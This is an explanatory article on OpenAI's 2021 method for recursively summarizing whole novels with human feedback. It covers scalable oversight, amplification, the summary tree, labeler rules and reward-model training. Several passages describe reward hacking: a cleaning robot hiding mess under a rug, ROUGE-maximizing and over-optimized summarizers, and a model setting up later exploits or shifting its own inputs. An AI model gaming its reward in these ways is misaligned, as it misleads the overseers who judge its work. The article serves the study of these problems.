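# Recursive Summarization of Entire Books with Human Feedback

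## Why summaries of whole books are hard to supervise

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), published by OpenAI in September 2021, describes a method for training a language model to summarize entire novels. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model, a version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, summarized short sections of a book, then summarized those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the whole book. Labelers, paid workers trained in the task, supervised these small steps without reading the book.

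Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Ryan Lowe, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano wrote the paper. They worked on OpenAI's alignment team, which studied how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions. They chose books as a test case. In its announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI explained that as models take on more complex tasks, people find it harder to make an informed judgment of the output and can miss subtle faults before the models are put to use. The team wanted people's ability to evaluate models to grow along with the models' abilities. OpenAI called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

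The training books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. The team chose narrative fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A news article can be summarized crudely by copying its first three sentences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their labelers preferred those sentences to the reference summary in a standard news dataset. No three sentences taken from a novel would summarize it, since almost any sentence in a novel describes a small detail of a scene. However, someone who reads the whole book can still judge a summary of it, so the team could train the model on quicker judgments and then use these slower ones to check how well the training had worked.

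### Scalable oversight

Training a model requires a training signal, which indicates which outputs are better. A program can compute this signal from the score in a video game, but a person has to supply it for a summary. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a good signal when a task is too long or too hard for people to judge directly.

The term "scalable oversight" comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. The real goal might be how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on these signals by hiding the mess under a rug, without achieving the real goal.

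Labelers in the book project needed more than 12 hours on average to read a novel, and training requires many judgments. Stiennon and colleagues, working with short Reddit posts, collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. If each comparison had required a fresh 12-hour reading, the labelers would have spent some 780,000 hours, or about 370 years of full-time work. One reader can judge several summaries of the same book, which reduces the total, but the model then learns from fewer books. Wu and colleagues estimated that naively collecting whole-book data would cost more than fifty times as much per data point as their own method.

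Scoring book summaries automatically still takes human work. The usual score, ROUGE, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Someone must have read the book to write that reference, and public collections of book summaries typically cover only hundreds of well-known titles. Training a model to raise its score causes a worse problem.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one model to imitate reference summaries of news articles and another to maximize ROUGE, which measures word overlap with those references. The ROUGE-trained model scored higher on single-word overlap, 41.16 against 38.30. But when people rated summaries of 100 articles for readability on a scale of 1 to 10, it scored 4.18, against 6.76 for the imitation model. Its summaries tended to break off into fragments.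 One ended in stray words and full stops but still scored higher on ROUGE than the imitation model's summary of the same article, 50.00 to 41.58. Training on a mixture of the two objectives raised readability to 7.04 and kept ROUGE above the imitation model's, so maximizing ROUGE hurt readability only when it was the sole objective.

ROUGE also becomes less reliable as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained to imitate people. On pairs from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Amodei and colleagues discuss the general pattern as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for the measure.

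*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later defined scalable oversight more strictly, as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Book summarization doesn't meet that definition, because the labelers had the skill to judge a summary and lacked only the time. The results therefore apply most directly to work that is too long to check, and only by extension to work that people couldn't understand even with unlimited time. The wider problem remains open, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is still no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable-oversight protocols in production.

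### How a model learns to summarize

Length was also a problem for the models of 2021. A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token is about three quarters of an English word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. For the GPT-3 models in the book project, it was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and the summary had to fit in there too. A novel of 100,000 words is about 65 times that long. Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model of 2026, gives a window of one million tokens. The limit is almost gone for ordinary books, but a person still needs 12 hours to read the novel.

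The book project followed the training recipe that Stiennon and colleagues had used on Reddit posts in 2020. The recipe begins with behavioral cloning, in which the model learns to imitate summaries written by people, called demonstrations. This trains the model to make human-written text likely, but doesn't distinguish serious departures from that text from minor ones. It may penalize a made-up fact no more than an odd choice of synonym, and the model learns to copy careless demonstrations as readily as careful ones.

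Training on comparisons gets closer to what people want. A labeler sees two summaries of the same text and picks the better one. The developers use thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives a summary of a text a higher score the more likely a labeler would be to prefer it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summarizer to produce summaries that score highly. The reward model stands in for the labelers because this training requires far more feedback than they could give. According to OpenAI, the summarizer in the 2020 work went through a million rounds of writing a summary and receiving a reward.

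Training on human feedback worked well for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's writer had supplied. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate people. Length accounts for some of the gain from feedback, since labelers tended to like longer summaries. Correcting for length cut the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 70% to 65%.

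But a reward model is also a proxy, and a summarizer can exploit its mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed the optimization further, labelers judged the summaries to be worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were the opposite of what labelers preferred. In one post, a man asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, and an over-optimized model summarized it as a garbled, swearing complaint about putting off a hobby. The researchers limited this problem by penalizing the summarizer for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model.

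At every stage, the method depends on labelers who can read the original, which takes about a minute for a Reddit post. Stiennon and colleagues identified the next step as tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output. One approach they suggested was to train models that help people evaluate it.

### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

Two proposals from 2018 already described that kind of help. Both rely on task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person or a model do or judge the larger task.

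*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls its version iterated amplification. A person receives a question that is hard to answer alone. The person poses subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number, and a copy of the current model answers each. The person then decides on a final answer, and the model trains to produce that answer directly from the original question. At first the copies are useless, and the model learns only the easy questions that the person can answer unaided. The person and the copies can then answer slightly harder questions together, the model learns these in turn, and the process repeats. The training signal comes from the gap between what the person can answer with several copies and what one copy can answer alone, so the scheme works only as long as that gap exists.

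Christiano and colleagues saw that dividing questions into smaller ones could cover material too large for anyone to read. Someone can divide a question about a hundred-page design document without having read all of it, then pass on questions about smaller and smaller parts. Their experiments, however, used five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program did the dividing instead of a person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this result did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

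*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses the difficulty of evaluation with recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent A₁ with ordinary reward modeling. They then use A₁ to help them judge a more capable agent A₂, use A₂ to help them judge A₃, and so on. One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Judging the novel would mean reading all of it, so helper agents extract the plot, check the grammar and summarize how the characters develop. People train the helpers on these narrower tasks.

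The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues also worried that if the agents helping people judge a new agent neglect some aspect of its work, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. Their other worry was that errors may accumulate, with small mistakes by one agent leading to larger ones in the next. If the errors stay within bounds, the case for trusting the last agent resembles a proof by induction, in which each agent is sound because people judged it with the help of a sound one.

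By 2021 Leike and Christiano were managing the book project together, and the method draws on both of their proposals. Wu and colleagues describe it as a specific instance of iterated amplification, and say it is also recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are seen as help for the person who judges the higher-level ones. A labeler who compares two summaries of a long section of a book reads the model's summaries of its parts, not the section itself.

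The book project used a simplified version of amplification. In amplification, a person, and perhaps later the model, decides how to break up the question. Here a fixed program cuts the text into pieces, and the model learns only to summarize what it receives. This made the experiment practical, but it does little to answer Christiano's open question about whether people can decompose real tasks. Training also starts from the leaves, the passages of original text at the bottom of the tree of summaries, whereas amplification would use the whole tree. The team moved upward only when the lower summaries looked reasonable, because judging a summary of nonsense wastes labelers' time.

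Amplification is also meant to end with a single model that answers the large question in one go, without the tree. A novel doesn't fit in a 2,048-token window, so the book project keeps the tree and has to run every new book through it. The helpers also differ from Leike's. His fantasy author has assistants with separate jobs, such as checking grammar, while in the book project one model writes the summaries at every level. Whatever that model tends to leave out is therefore also missing from the summaries the labeler reads.

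The project tests both whether a model can write a sensible summary of a whole novel and whether people who have not read the novel can train it to do so. The first may be possible without the second, since a model with a large enough context window might summarize the book well without this kind of supervision. The cause of a bad summary is harder to identify. It could be a weak model, a poor way of dividing the text, or labelers who approved a false statement because the summaries they were given already contained it.

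## How the system divides a book and summarizes the summaries

A novel is far longer than the model's context window, so a program has to cut it into pieces before the model can read it. The program first applies hand-written rules to remove publishing details and other material before and after the story. These rules sometimes miss passages, so Wu and colleagues told labelers to write an empty summary for any that remained.

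Next, the program divides the remaining text into parts of similar length. If a part is still too long to summarize directly, the program divides it again. It uses rules of thumb to find natural places to cut, such as chapter boundaries and repeated line breaks, but a cut can still fall in the middle of a scene.

The model then summarizes each piece, and the program joins neighboring summaries into new texts for it to summarize, until only one summary is left. In simplified form, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix looks like this:

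```
summarize(text, depth, earlier):
    if text is short enough to summarize directly:
        input = text
    else:
        input = nothing
        for each piece in split(text):
            add summarize(piece, depth + 1, earlier) to input
    summary = model(input, previous context = earlier[depth])
    add summary to earlier[depth]
    return summary

summarize(whole book, depth = 0, earlier = empty)
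```

The function starts by dividing the whole book and calls itself on every piece, so the model builds the summaries up from the passages. The model summarizes the first group of consecutive passages and writes the summary that covers them before moving on to the next group.

### Height, depth and length

The result is a tree of summarization tasks. Height counts levels up from the book's text, and depth counts levels down from the final summary. A typical novel in the project produced a tree of this shape:

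```
1 final summary                height 3, depth 0
    about 3 summaries          height 2, depth 1
        about 20 summaries     height 1, depth 2
            about 200 leaves   height 0, depth 3
                the text of the book
```

Wu and colleagues give the figures 200 and 20, and the figure 3 follows from joining up to eight summaries at a time. The final summary always has depth 0, and its height depends on the book's length. Leaf tasks always have height 0, but their depth can vary within a book because some parts need more cuts than others. Trees rarely reached height 4.

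| Height | What the model summarizes | Limit on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 and above | Usually up to 8 summaries, sometimes only 2 | 384 tokens |

The team aimed to shorten the text by a factor of 5 to 10 at each step, and the token limits roughly match this target. Cutting 600 tokens to 128 shortens the text by a factor of 4.7. At height 1, between 10 and 13 full-length leaf summaries total 1,280 to 1,664 tokens, so a 192-token summary shortens them by a factor of about 7 to 9. Compression is usually lower at the top of the tree, where only two or three summaries may remain to join.

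The team raised the summary limit from 192 to 384 tokens partway through the project, though typical summaries stayed much closer to the old limit. Eight summaries of 384 tokens would total 3,072, more than the window could hold, but summaries seldom reached their limits. The system cut off any that ran over before labelers saw them.

Wu and colleagues list making the leaves too large among their mistakes. The reward model worked less well on 600-token passages than it had on Reddit posts in the earlier project. They say they might have learned much sooner that the method could work if they had used shorter passages and summaries.

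### Previous context

A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to understand on its own, because characters appear without introduction and a pronoun may refer to someone named pages earlier. The program therefore places earlier summaries from the same depth, in order, before the text to be summarized. Wu and colleagues call these summaries the previous context. In their example, a model summarizing pages 5 and 6 also reads the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

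The model's input consists of the previous context, a divider, the text to summarize, and the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), after which the model writes its summary. The program includes as many earlier summaries as fit while leaving room for a new summary of maximum length, dropping the oldest text first. In early tests, a model trained to imitate labelers' summaries predicted those summaries better when it had previous context.

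Wu and colleagues also tried including earlier passages of the book unsummarized. These contain more information than the summaries, but the results were worse, which they attributed to the short context window. A leaf task uses about 600 tokens for the passage and reserves 128 for the summary, leaving 1,320 for earlier context. That space can hold either ten full-length leaf summaries, covering about 6,000 tokens of the book, or just over two of the original passages. With windows hundreds of times larger, this trade-off doesn't arise for most novels, so the finding applies mainly to the models of 2021.

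Composition tasks had less room for previous context. Thirteen full-length leaf summaries take up 1,664 tokens, and with 192 reserved for the output, only 192 remain, enough for one earlier summary at full length. Most summaries were shorter than the limit, so there was often room for more, but the tasks covering the longest stretches of the book still had the least.

The caption to the paper's main diagram describes previous context as coming from the same height, but the appendix specifies the same depth. The two rules give the same result in a regular tree, but depth is the better choice in an uneven one, because summaries that the program will later join always share a depth and may differ in height. In their guidelines, labelers were asked to make each summary flow from the end of the previous context, so that the joined text would read continuously.

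Previous context covers only earlier parts of the book, so when the model summarizes chapter 2, it can't take into account that a detail becomes important in chapter 30. The context also consists of the model's own summaries, so a mistake about a character can affect the summaries of later passages as well as the levels above.

### A worked example: *Romeo and Juliet*

OpenAI published sample trees for several public-domain books, including Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet*. Dynamically Typed's short web article *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts from OpenAI's demonstration page. *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!*, an article from the Indian business school Praxis, gives the same counts for the play and the lowest level of summaries.

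| Level | Number of summaries | Total words | Compression from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the play | none | 25,433 | none |
| Height 0 | 72 | 5,809 | 4.4-fold |
| Height 1 | 7 | 692 | 8.4-fold |
| Height 2 | 1 | 116 | 6.0-fold |

The final summary is about 219 times shorter than the play. The program cut the text into passages averaging 353 words, and the model summarized each in about 81 words. The program then joined about ten of these summaries at a time, and the model reduced each group from about 830 words to 99. In the last step, the model combined seven summaries into one. The first step compressed the text slightly less than the target range's 5-fold minimum, and the other two steps were within the range.

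The summaries changed little in length from level to level (81, 99, then 116 words), but the amount of the play each one covered grew from 353 words to about 3,600 and then to the whole text. A passage at the bottom of the tree has its own 81-word summary, but its average share of the final summary is only 1.6 words, so most passages cannot be represented there.

This much space allows the lower-level summaries to be detailed. Praxis reproduces 97 words of a summary of the balcony scene, which follow the conversation almost line by line: Juliet asks how Romeo got into the garden, he answers that love helped him over the walls, she warns that her kinsmen will kill him, and so on. At the top of the tree, the model had 116 words for the entire tragedy.

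The example illustrates the procedure better than it demonstrates the quality of the summaries, because GPT-3 had seen these sample books in its original training, as OpenAI acknowledges. The final summary still makes a serious error by saying that Romeo buys the poison to kill Juliet.

### Why a program makes the cuts

Wu and colleagues describe task decomposition in general as two operations, decomposing, which means asking for answers to simpler tasks, and responding, which means using those answers to do the original task. A model could learn both. In their example, someone asks for a research report on climate change interventions. A useful first subtask is to list the most promising interventions, which leads to narrower questions such as how effective reducing food waste is. Choosing these questions well takes some knowledge of the subject.

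Summarization needs much less judgment at the decomposition stage. Summaries of the parts of a text clearly help summarize the whole, and a program can find the parts by counting tokens, so the team used one to divide the text. The procedure still requests one subtask at a time, a useful feature of the general design that lets each subtask draw on earlier results. The model therefore has the summary of one passage when it starts on the next.

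The program divides the text without regard to the plot, so it can separate a question from its answer. It also can't go back to an earlier chapter when a forgotten character returns. Wu and colleagues thought a learned method of dividing the text might help with some of these problems, though not with themes that build up through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary.

Later work has tried giving the model more control. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had models write code that examines a long input, splits it and calls a model on the pieces. The first attempt at dividing the task mattered for overall performance, though the models often recovered from a poor start. But in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) returned the division to a fixed planner, which set how to split the input, how many pieces to make and when to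 stop. This beat the model-written approach in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the weaker models gained up to 21.9 points in average accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from avoiding code that crashes rather than from better splits. The tasks involved searching, combining and comparing information and understanding code, so the results don't settle which approach would summarize a novel better, but they do suggest that a programmed split was a reasonable choice for a model as limited as GPT-3.

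### One model for every level

The fixed split also makes the tasks very similar. The model always receives a text in the same format and writes a shorter one, whether the input is a page of dialogue or a dozen joined summaries. Wu and colleagues began with separate models for height 0 and height 1, then switched to training one model for all heights after finding that it worked better. They still sometimes used different versions of the model at different levels when building trees for labelers, because the best version for passages wasn't always the best for joined summaries.

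### Why the same book can produce different summaries

The cutting program takes a random seed, a number that changes where the cuts fall without changing the program's preferences about length and chapter breaks. Wu and colleagues found that changing the seed led to "significant variation in the summaries", even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same output for the same input.

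Because of the tree structure, a small shift in where the text is cut can have a large effect. Moving a cut by a paragraph changes which events must fit into a 128-token summary, so the summary may keep a different detail. That detail then appears both in the text for the next level and in the previous context for later passages. Many such differences accumulate by the final summary.

The system can produce different summaries of the same book depending on where the text is cut, so one summary may miss a plot point because of an unlucky cut. To reduce noise in the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues generated three summaries per book from each model, using different cuts. They didn't report how much of the variation in quality came from the cuts alone.

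### Books of any length

According to OpenAI, one advantage of the method is that neither the model's context window nor the length of the training books limits the length of the books it can summarize. A summary at height 1 covers up to 13 passages of 600 tokens, or about 5,900 words of the book. Each further level multiplies this by up to eight, giving about 47,000 words at height 2 and 370,000 at height 3. This fits the observed trees, where *Romeo and Juliet* ended at height 2, most novels needed height 3, and very few books needed more.

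The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the book's length. A typical novel takes about 224 tasks, of which about 200 are leaf tasks, and Wu and colleagues confirm that leaf tasks use most of the computation. They also report believable summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words.

The procedure can process a book of any length, but it won't necessarily summarize it well. The final summary is limited to 384 tokens regardless of the book's length, so if a book is ten times as long, each passage's share of the summary is a tenth as large. Each additional level of summarizing also gives the model another chance to drop a detail or get one wrong.

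### Tracing a statement back to the book

The system keeps every intermediate summary, so a reader can trace a claim in the final summary back to the book. The reader finds the claim in one of the summaries directly below, then repeats this at each level until they reach a passage of the original text. OpenAI released a summary explorer with its sample books so that people could try this.

For *Romeo and Juliet*, the search would involve at most the 692 words at height 1, about 830 words of leaf summaries, and one passage of some 353 words, for a total of roughly 1,900 words, or 7% of the play. Someone who finds a mistake this way can also see the level at which it first appears. Dynamically Typed points out that comparing adjacent levels also shows what the model left out as it moved up the tree. But omissions are harder to find than false statements, because the final summary doesn't indicate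 where to look.

Wu and colleagues claim only that a reader can trace "a relatively isolated fact" back to the text. The death of a character may lead to a single passage, but a statement that two friends slowly grow apart may draw on dozens. Previous context also complicates the search, since the model can take a name or an event from an earlier summary instead of the text below. If the model adds something from its original training, there may be no passage to find. Wu and colleagues describe the benefit as making it easier to trace "what the model is thinking", but the tree records only what the model read and wrote at each step. A reader still has to infer why it kept one detail and dropped another.

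## How people judged the parts and trained the model

The labelers' preferences largely determined which details the model learned to keep or drop. To get consistent judgments, Wu and colleagues reused the process OpenAI had developed for its work on Reddit posts, along with many of the same labelers.

### The labelers

OpenAI developed that process after a disappointing earlier project. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the labelers in that project often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the quality of the trained models reflected this. For the Reddit work, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they evaluated.

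New labelers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

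Labelers on the book project also earned an hourly wage and received extensive training materials. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. The paper's acknowledgments list 42 of them by name. A second labeler often reviewed a finished task in detail, and the first could reply to the review. Labelers and researchers also exchanged feedback frequently on Slack.

### What a labeler saw

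Labelers worked on a website designed for these tasks. They read the previous context and then the text to summarize, which was either a passage of the book or a run of joined summaries. They then wrote a summary in a demonstration task, or chose the better of two model summaries in a comparison task. Reading the text took much of the time, so labelers usually compared three summaries of the same text, which gave three pairs.

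The instructions set out four criteria:

- **Coverage:** the summary includes the important information and leaves out minor details.
- **Accuracy:** everything in the summary is faithful to the passage.
- **Coherence:** the summary is clear and logical when read without the passage.
- **Abstraction:** the summary describes larger developments and themes instead of listing events. This mattered mainly at higher levels of the tree, and labelers decided how much weight to give it.

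Labelers also followed some rules of style. They preferred the present tense, made sure a new reader could tell whom each pronoun meant, and used line breaks to mark a change of scene. If a reader couldn't be sure of something, the summary had to mark the uncertainty in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]".

The criteria can conflict. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from Reddit, in which a woman fears that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but included doubts about trying on dresses that she had not expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

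Besides choosing between summaries, labelers rated them from 1 to 7, both overall and on the main criteria, and sometimes highlighted faulty phrases. These ratings give detail about each criterion that a choice between two summaries doesn't record. Wu and colleagues collected the ratings and highlights for evaluation and later experiments, and trained the summarizer only on the demonstrations and choices. They also tried training a reward model to predict the ratings, and it was about as accurate as one trained on choices. Training on the highlighted errors first did not improve the reward model, though they described this attempt as very exploratory.

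### Judging a summary by its length

Labelers in the Reddit project had preferred longer summaries, and the models had learned to write as much as the limit allowed. The reward model was more biased toward length than people were. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

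To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, labelers were to imagine that each writer had been given that length as a limit, and choose the summary that used its limit better. A 100-token summary of the three main events in a chapter could therefore beat a 200-token summary that covered the same events and also described the weather. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on ratings, so they did not correct their results for it.

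If labelers follow this rule, their comparisons don't train the model to favor one length over another. The model learned about length from the demonstrations instead. Labelers received a range of target lengths for these, typically between half the limit and the full limit, and could go 20% over or under.

Later studies also found a bias toward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several in which people comparing two responses tended to choose the longer one. It also cites experiments in which developers tried to remove the bias from the data or the reward model, which weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate at predicting people's choices. The book project addressed the bias earlier, in its instructions to the people judging summaries, which works only if they can ignore length.

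### Judging a summary against the model's input

The most important rule was that labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had received. For a leaf task, that text was a passage of the book. At every higher level, it consisted of summaries, usually written by a model, which the labeler did not check against the book.

An invented example shows the consequence. In a novel, Anna lends her brother Tom the money for a boat. The model reverses the roles in its leaf summary and writes that Tom lends Anna the money. At height 1, a labeler reads this statement among a dozen joined summaries and compares two new summaries, which are identical except for one sentence:

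- Summary A: "Tom pays for Anna's boat."
- Summary B: "Anna pays for Tom's boat."

The labeler should choose A because it matches the input, even though B is true of the book. If scored on the accuracy scale from the Reddit project, A could receive a 7 out of 7. A summary that contradicted its source on even a minor point could receive at most a 5 on that scale.

A good reason to prefer A is that the model could not see the passage when it wrote these summaries. B could only be a lucky guess, and rewarding it would encourage the model to contradict its sources. Labelers should catch the mistake in the leaf task, where they can see the passage, but they saw only a sample of those tasks. Their judgments also helped train later versions of the model and did not correct the tree that contained the mistake.

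If every summary in the tree is faithful to its input, the final summary will be faithful to the book, but small failure rates compound. If a fact has a 95% chance of surviving each step unchanged, its chance of surviving four levels of summaries is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, even though a labeler checking any one step would usually find nothing wrong.

Labelers could flag bad inputs in composition tasks by rating the text's coherence. These ratings could identify a garbled summary but would miss the sentence about Tom lending Anna money, which is coherent. Labelers also agreed with each other less often when they found the input less coherent, so poor lower-level summaries made the judgments above them less reliable. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labelers and models consult the book, but chose the simpler design because of the short context window and the extra work.

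### The training loop

The team trained the model by repeating four steps:

1. Divide a book and summarize its parts with the best available models, which produces a tree of tasks with their inputs.
2. Choose a task from the tree.
3. Give the input to a labeler, who either writes a demonstration or compares two summaries from the model that the team wants to train.
4. Train the model on the new data, using behavioral cloning for demonstrations and reinforcement learning for comparisons.

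Having people write all the lower-level summaries in the first step would have cost far too much. For much of the project, the team chose tasks only from the beginning of each book, so they didn't need to build the whole tree.

To get two different summaries of the same text for a comparison, the researchers usually ran the model at temperature 1. At this setting, the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated.

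The comparisons first train the reward model. Wu and colleagues followed the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues, who give this formula for the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

```
loss(r_θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_i) − r_θ(x, y_1−i) ) ]
```

Here x is the text the model received, and y₀ and y₁ are the two summaries. The labeler preferred yᵢ, where i is 0 or 1, and y₁₋ᵢ is the other summary. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives a summary y of the text x the score r_θ(x, y). E is the average over all the comparisons in the dataset, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability.

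If the two summaries have equal scores, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers either one is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce this loss raises the scores of the summaries that labelers chose relative to those they rejected.

Only the difference between scores matters in this formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change its value. Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, which made different training runs easier to compare. Under the rule about inputs, x contains only summaries above the leaves, so the reward model scores those summaries without access to the book's text.

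Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizer on the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from demonstrations:

```
R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − β log[ π_φ^RL(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x) ]
```

R(x, y) is the reward for writing summary y of text x. The term π_φ^RL(y|x) is the probability that the summarizer in training, with parameters φ, gives to that summary, and π^SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original model, trained on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gives to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the summaries that the summarizer in training writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

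Wu and colleagues set β to 0.02 in most runs, after trying 0.01 and 0.03 earlier in the project. If the new model makes each token of a 100-token summary 1.65 times as likely as the original model did, the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5 per token, or 50 in total, and the penalty is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point. The change increases the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 1 point. By the first formula, a 1-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the summary.

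Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the summarizer to keep trying varied wording instead of settling on a single style. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, since that model's scores for unfamiliar text may be wrong.

### One reward for each task

In reinforcement learning, an episode is a sequence of actions for which a model receives its reward. Wu and colleagues treated each summarization task as a separate episode, and the reward for one summary did not affect the reward for any other in the tree. Most of their runs had 150,000 episodes.

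If a leaf summary leaves out a letter that turns out to explain the ending, the harm to the final summary doesn't lower the model's reward for that leaf. The model can learn to keep such a detail only if it seems important to labelers reading the passage. But each judgment applies to one short text, and the team doesn't need to work out which of some 200 leaf summaries made a final summary good or bad.

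Rewarding the final result is harder for book summaries than for tasks where a program can check the answer, because a novel has no single correct summary. *ReSum* (2025) trains an AI agent on questions with known answers. The agent searches for the answer, periodically summarizes what it has found, and continues from the summary. Another model checks the final answer against the correct one, and every segment of the search receives the same reward of 0 or 1.

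Even when the final result can be measured, it is hard to tell how much each step contributed to it. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to update a summary as it reads in *MaxIM*, call this a severe bottleneck for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method also rewards each step, but the reward is an estimate of how much information the summary retains about the text so far and doesn't use human preferences. The method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on tests with scientific papers and long conversations.

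Separate rewards also have a safety advantage. If some of the reward for a height 1 summary had gone to the leaf summaries below it, the model could have gotten a higher reward by making the leaves easy to summarize. A leaf that reported one simple event and ignored everything else would help the summary above it score well, because labelers compared that summary only with the leaves. *MONA* (2025) argues more generally that a model rewarded only for its current step has no reason to set up a later exploit. Its method adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Labelers in the book project provided something similar when they judged which details were important, but without knowing the rest of the plot.

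### From the first leaves to the full tree

The team trained the model in stages, starting at the beginning of each book:

| Stage | Tasks used for training |
|---|---|
| First leaves | The first 10 to 13 leaf tasks |
| First subtree | The first leaves, and the height 1 task that combines their summaries |
| Full tree | Tasks from every level and every part of the book |

Wu and colleagues added the height 1 task once the leaf summaries looked reasonable, and moved to the full tree later. They made these decisions informally, whenever they thought the model was "good enough" at the earlier tasks. They kept the data from each stage and trained on all of it in the next.

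The first two stages cover only a small part of a novel. A typical book has about 200 leaves, so the first subtree covers the opening 5% to 7%. Its height 1 task also has no previous context, because the model hasn't yet written any other summaries at that depth. A model trained only on first subtrees has therefore not been trained to combine summaries from the middle of a story.

For the full tree, the team chose a depth at random and then a task at that depth. In a typical tree with four depths, this makes the final summary as likely to be chosen as all 200 leaves combined. During reinforcement learning, only about a third of the tasks were leaf tasks, although leaves make up about 90% of the work when the model summarizes a book. Relative to their share of the work, the model therefore got more practice on tasks near the top of the tree and less on the leaf summaries that all the others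 depend on.

Wu and colleagues regretted two choices from the first stage, making the leaf passages too long and usually having labelers do all the first leaves of a book in one sitting. Working in one sitting saved time because the labelers already knew the story so far. But they had read the full text of the earlier passages, while the model had only its summaries, a problem the team called "contamination". A labeler might know from two pages earlier that "the captain" was a woman named Ruth, and prefer a summary that used her name. If the name was missing from the model's input, that choice could teach the model only that guessing is sometimes rewarded.

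For a time, the reward model received different previous contexts for the two summaries in a pair, although the labeler had usually seen the same context for both. Wu and colleagues concluded that they should probably have set up the tasks from the start so that people and models saw the same text.

### When the model changes its own inputs

Training in stages also addressed a problem called auto-induced distributional shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term for cases in which an algorithm changes the kind of inputs it receives. Its main example is a news recommendation system, which can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better, but also by changing their interests or driving away users who are hard to predict.

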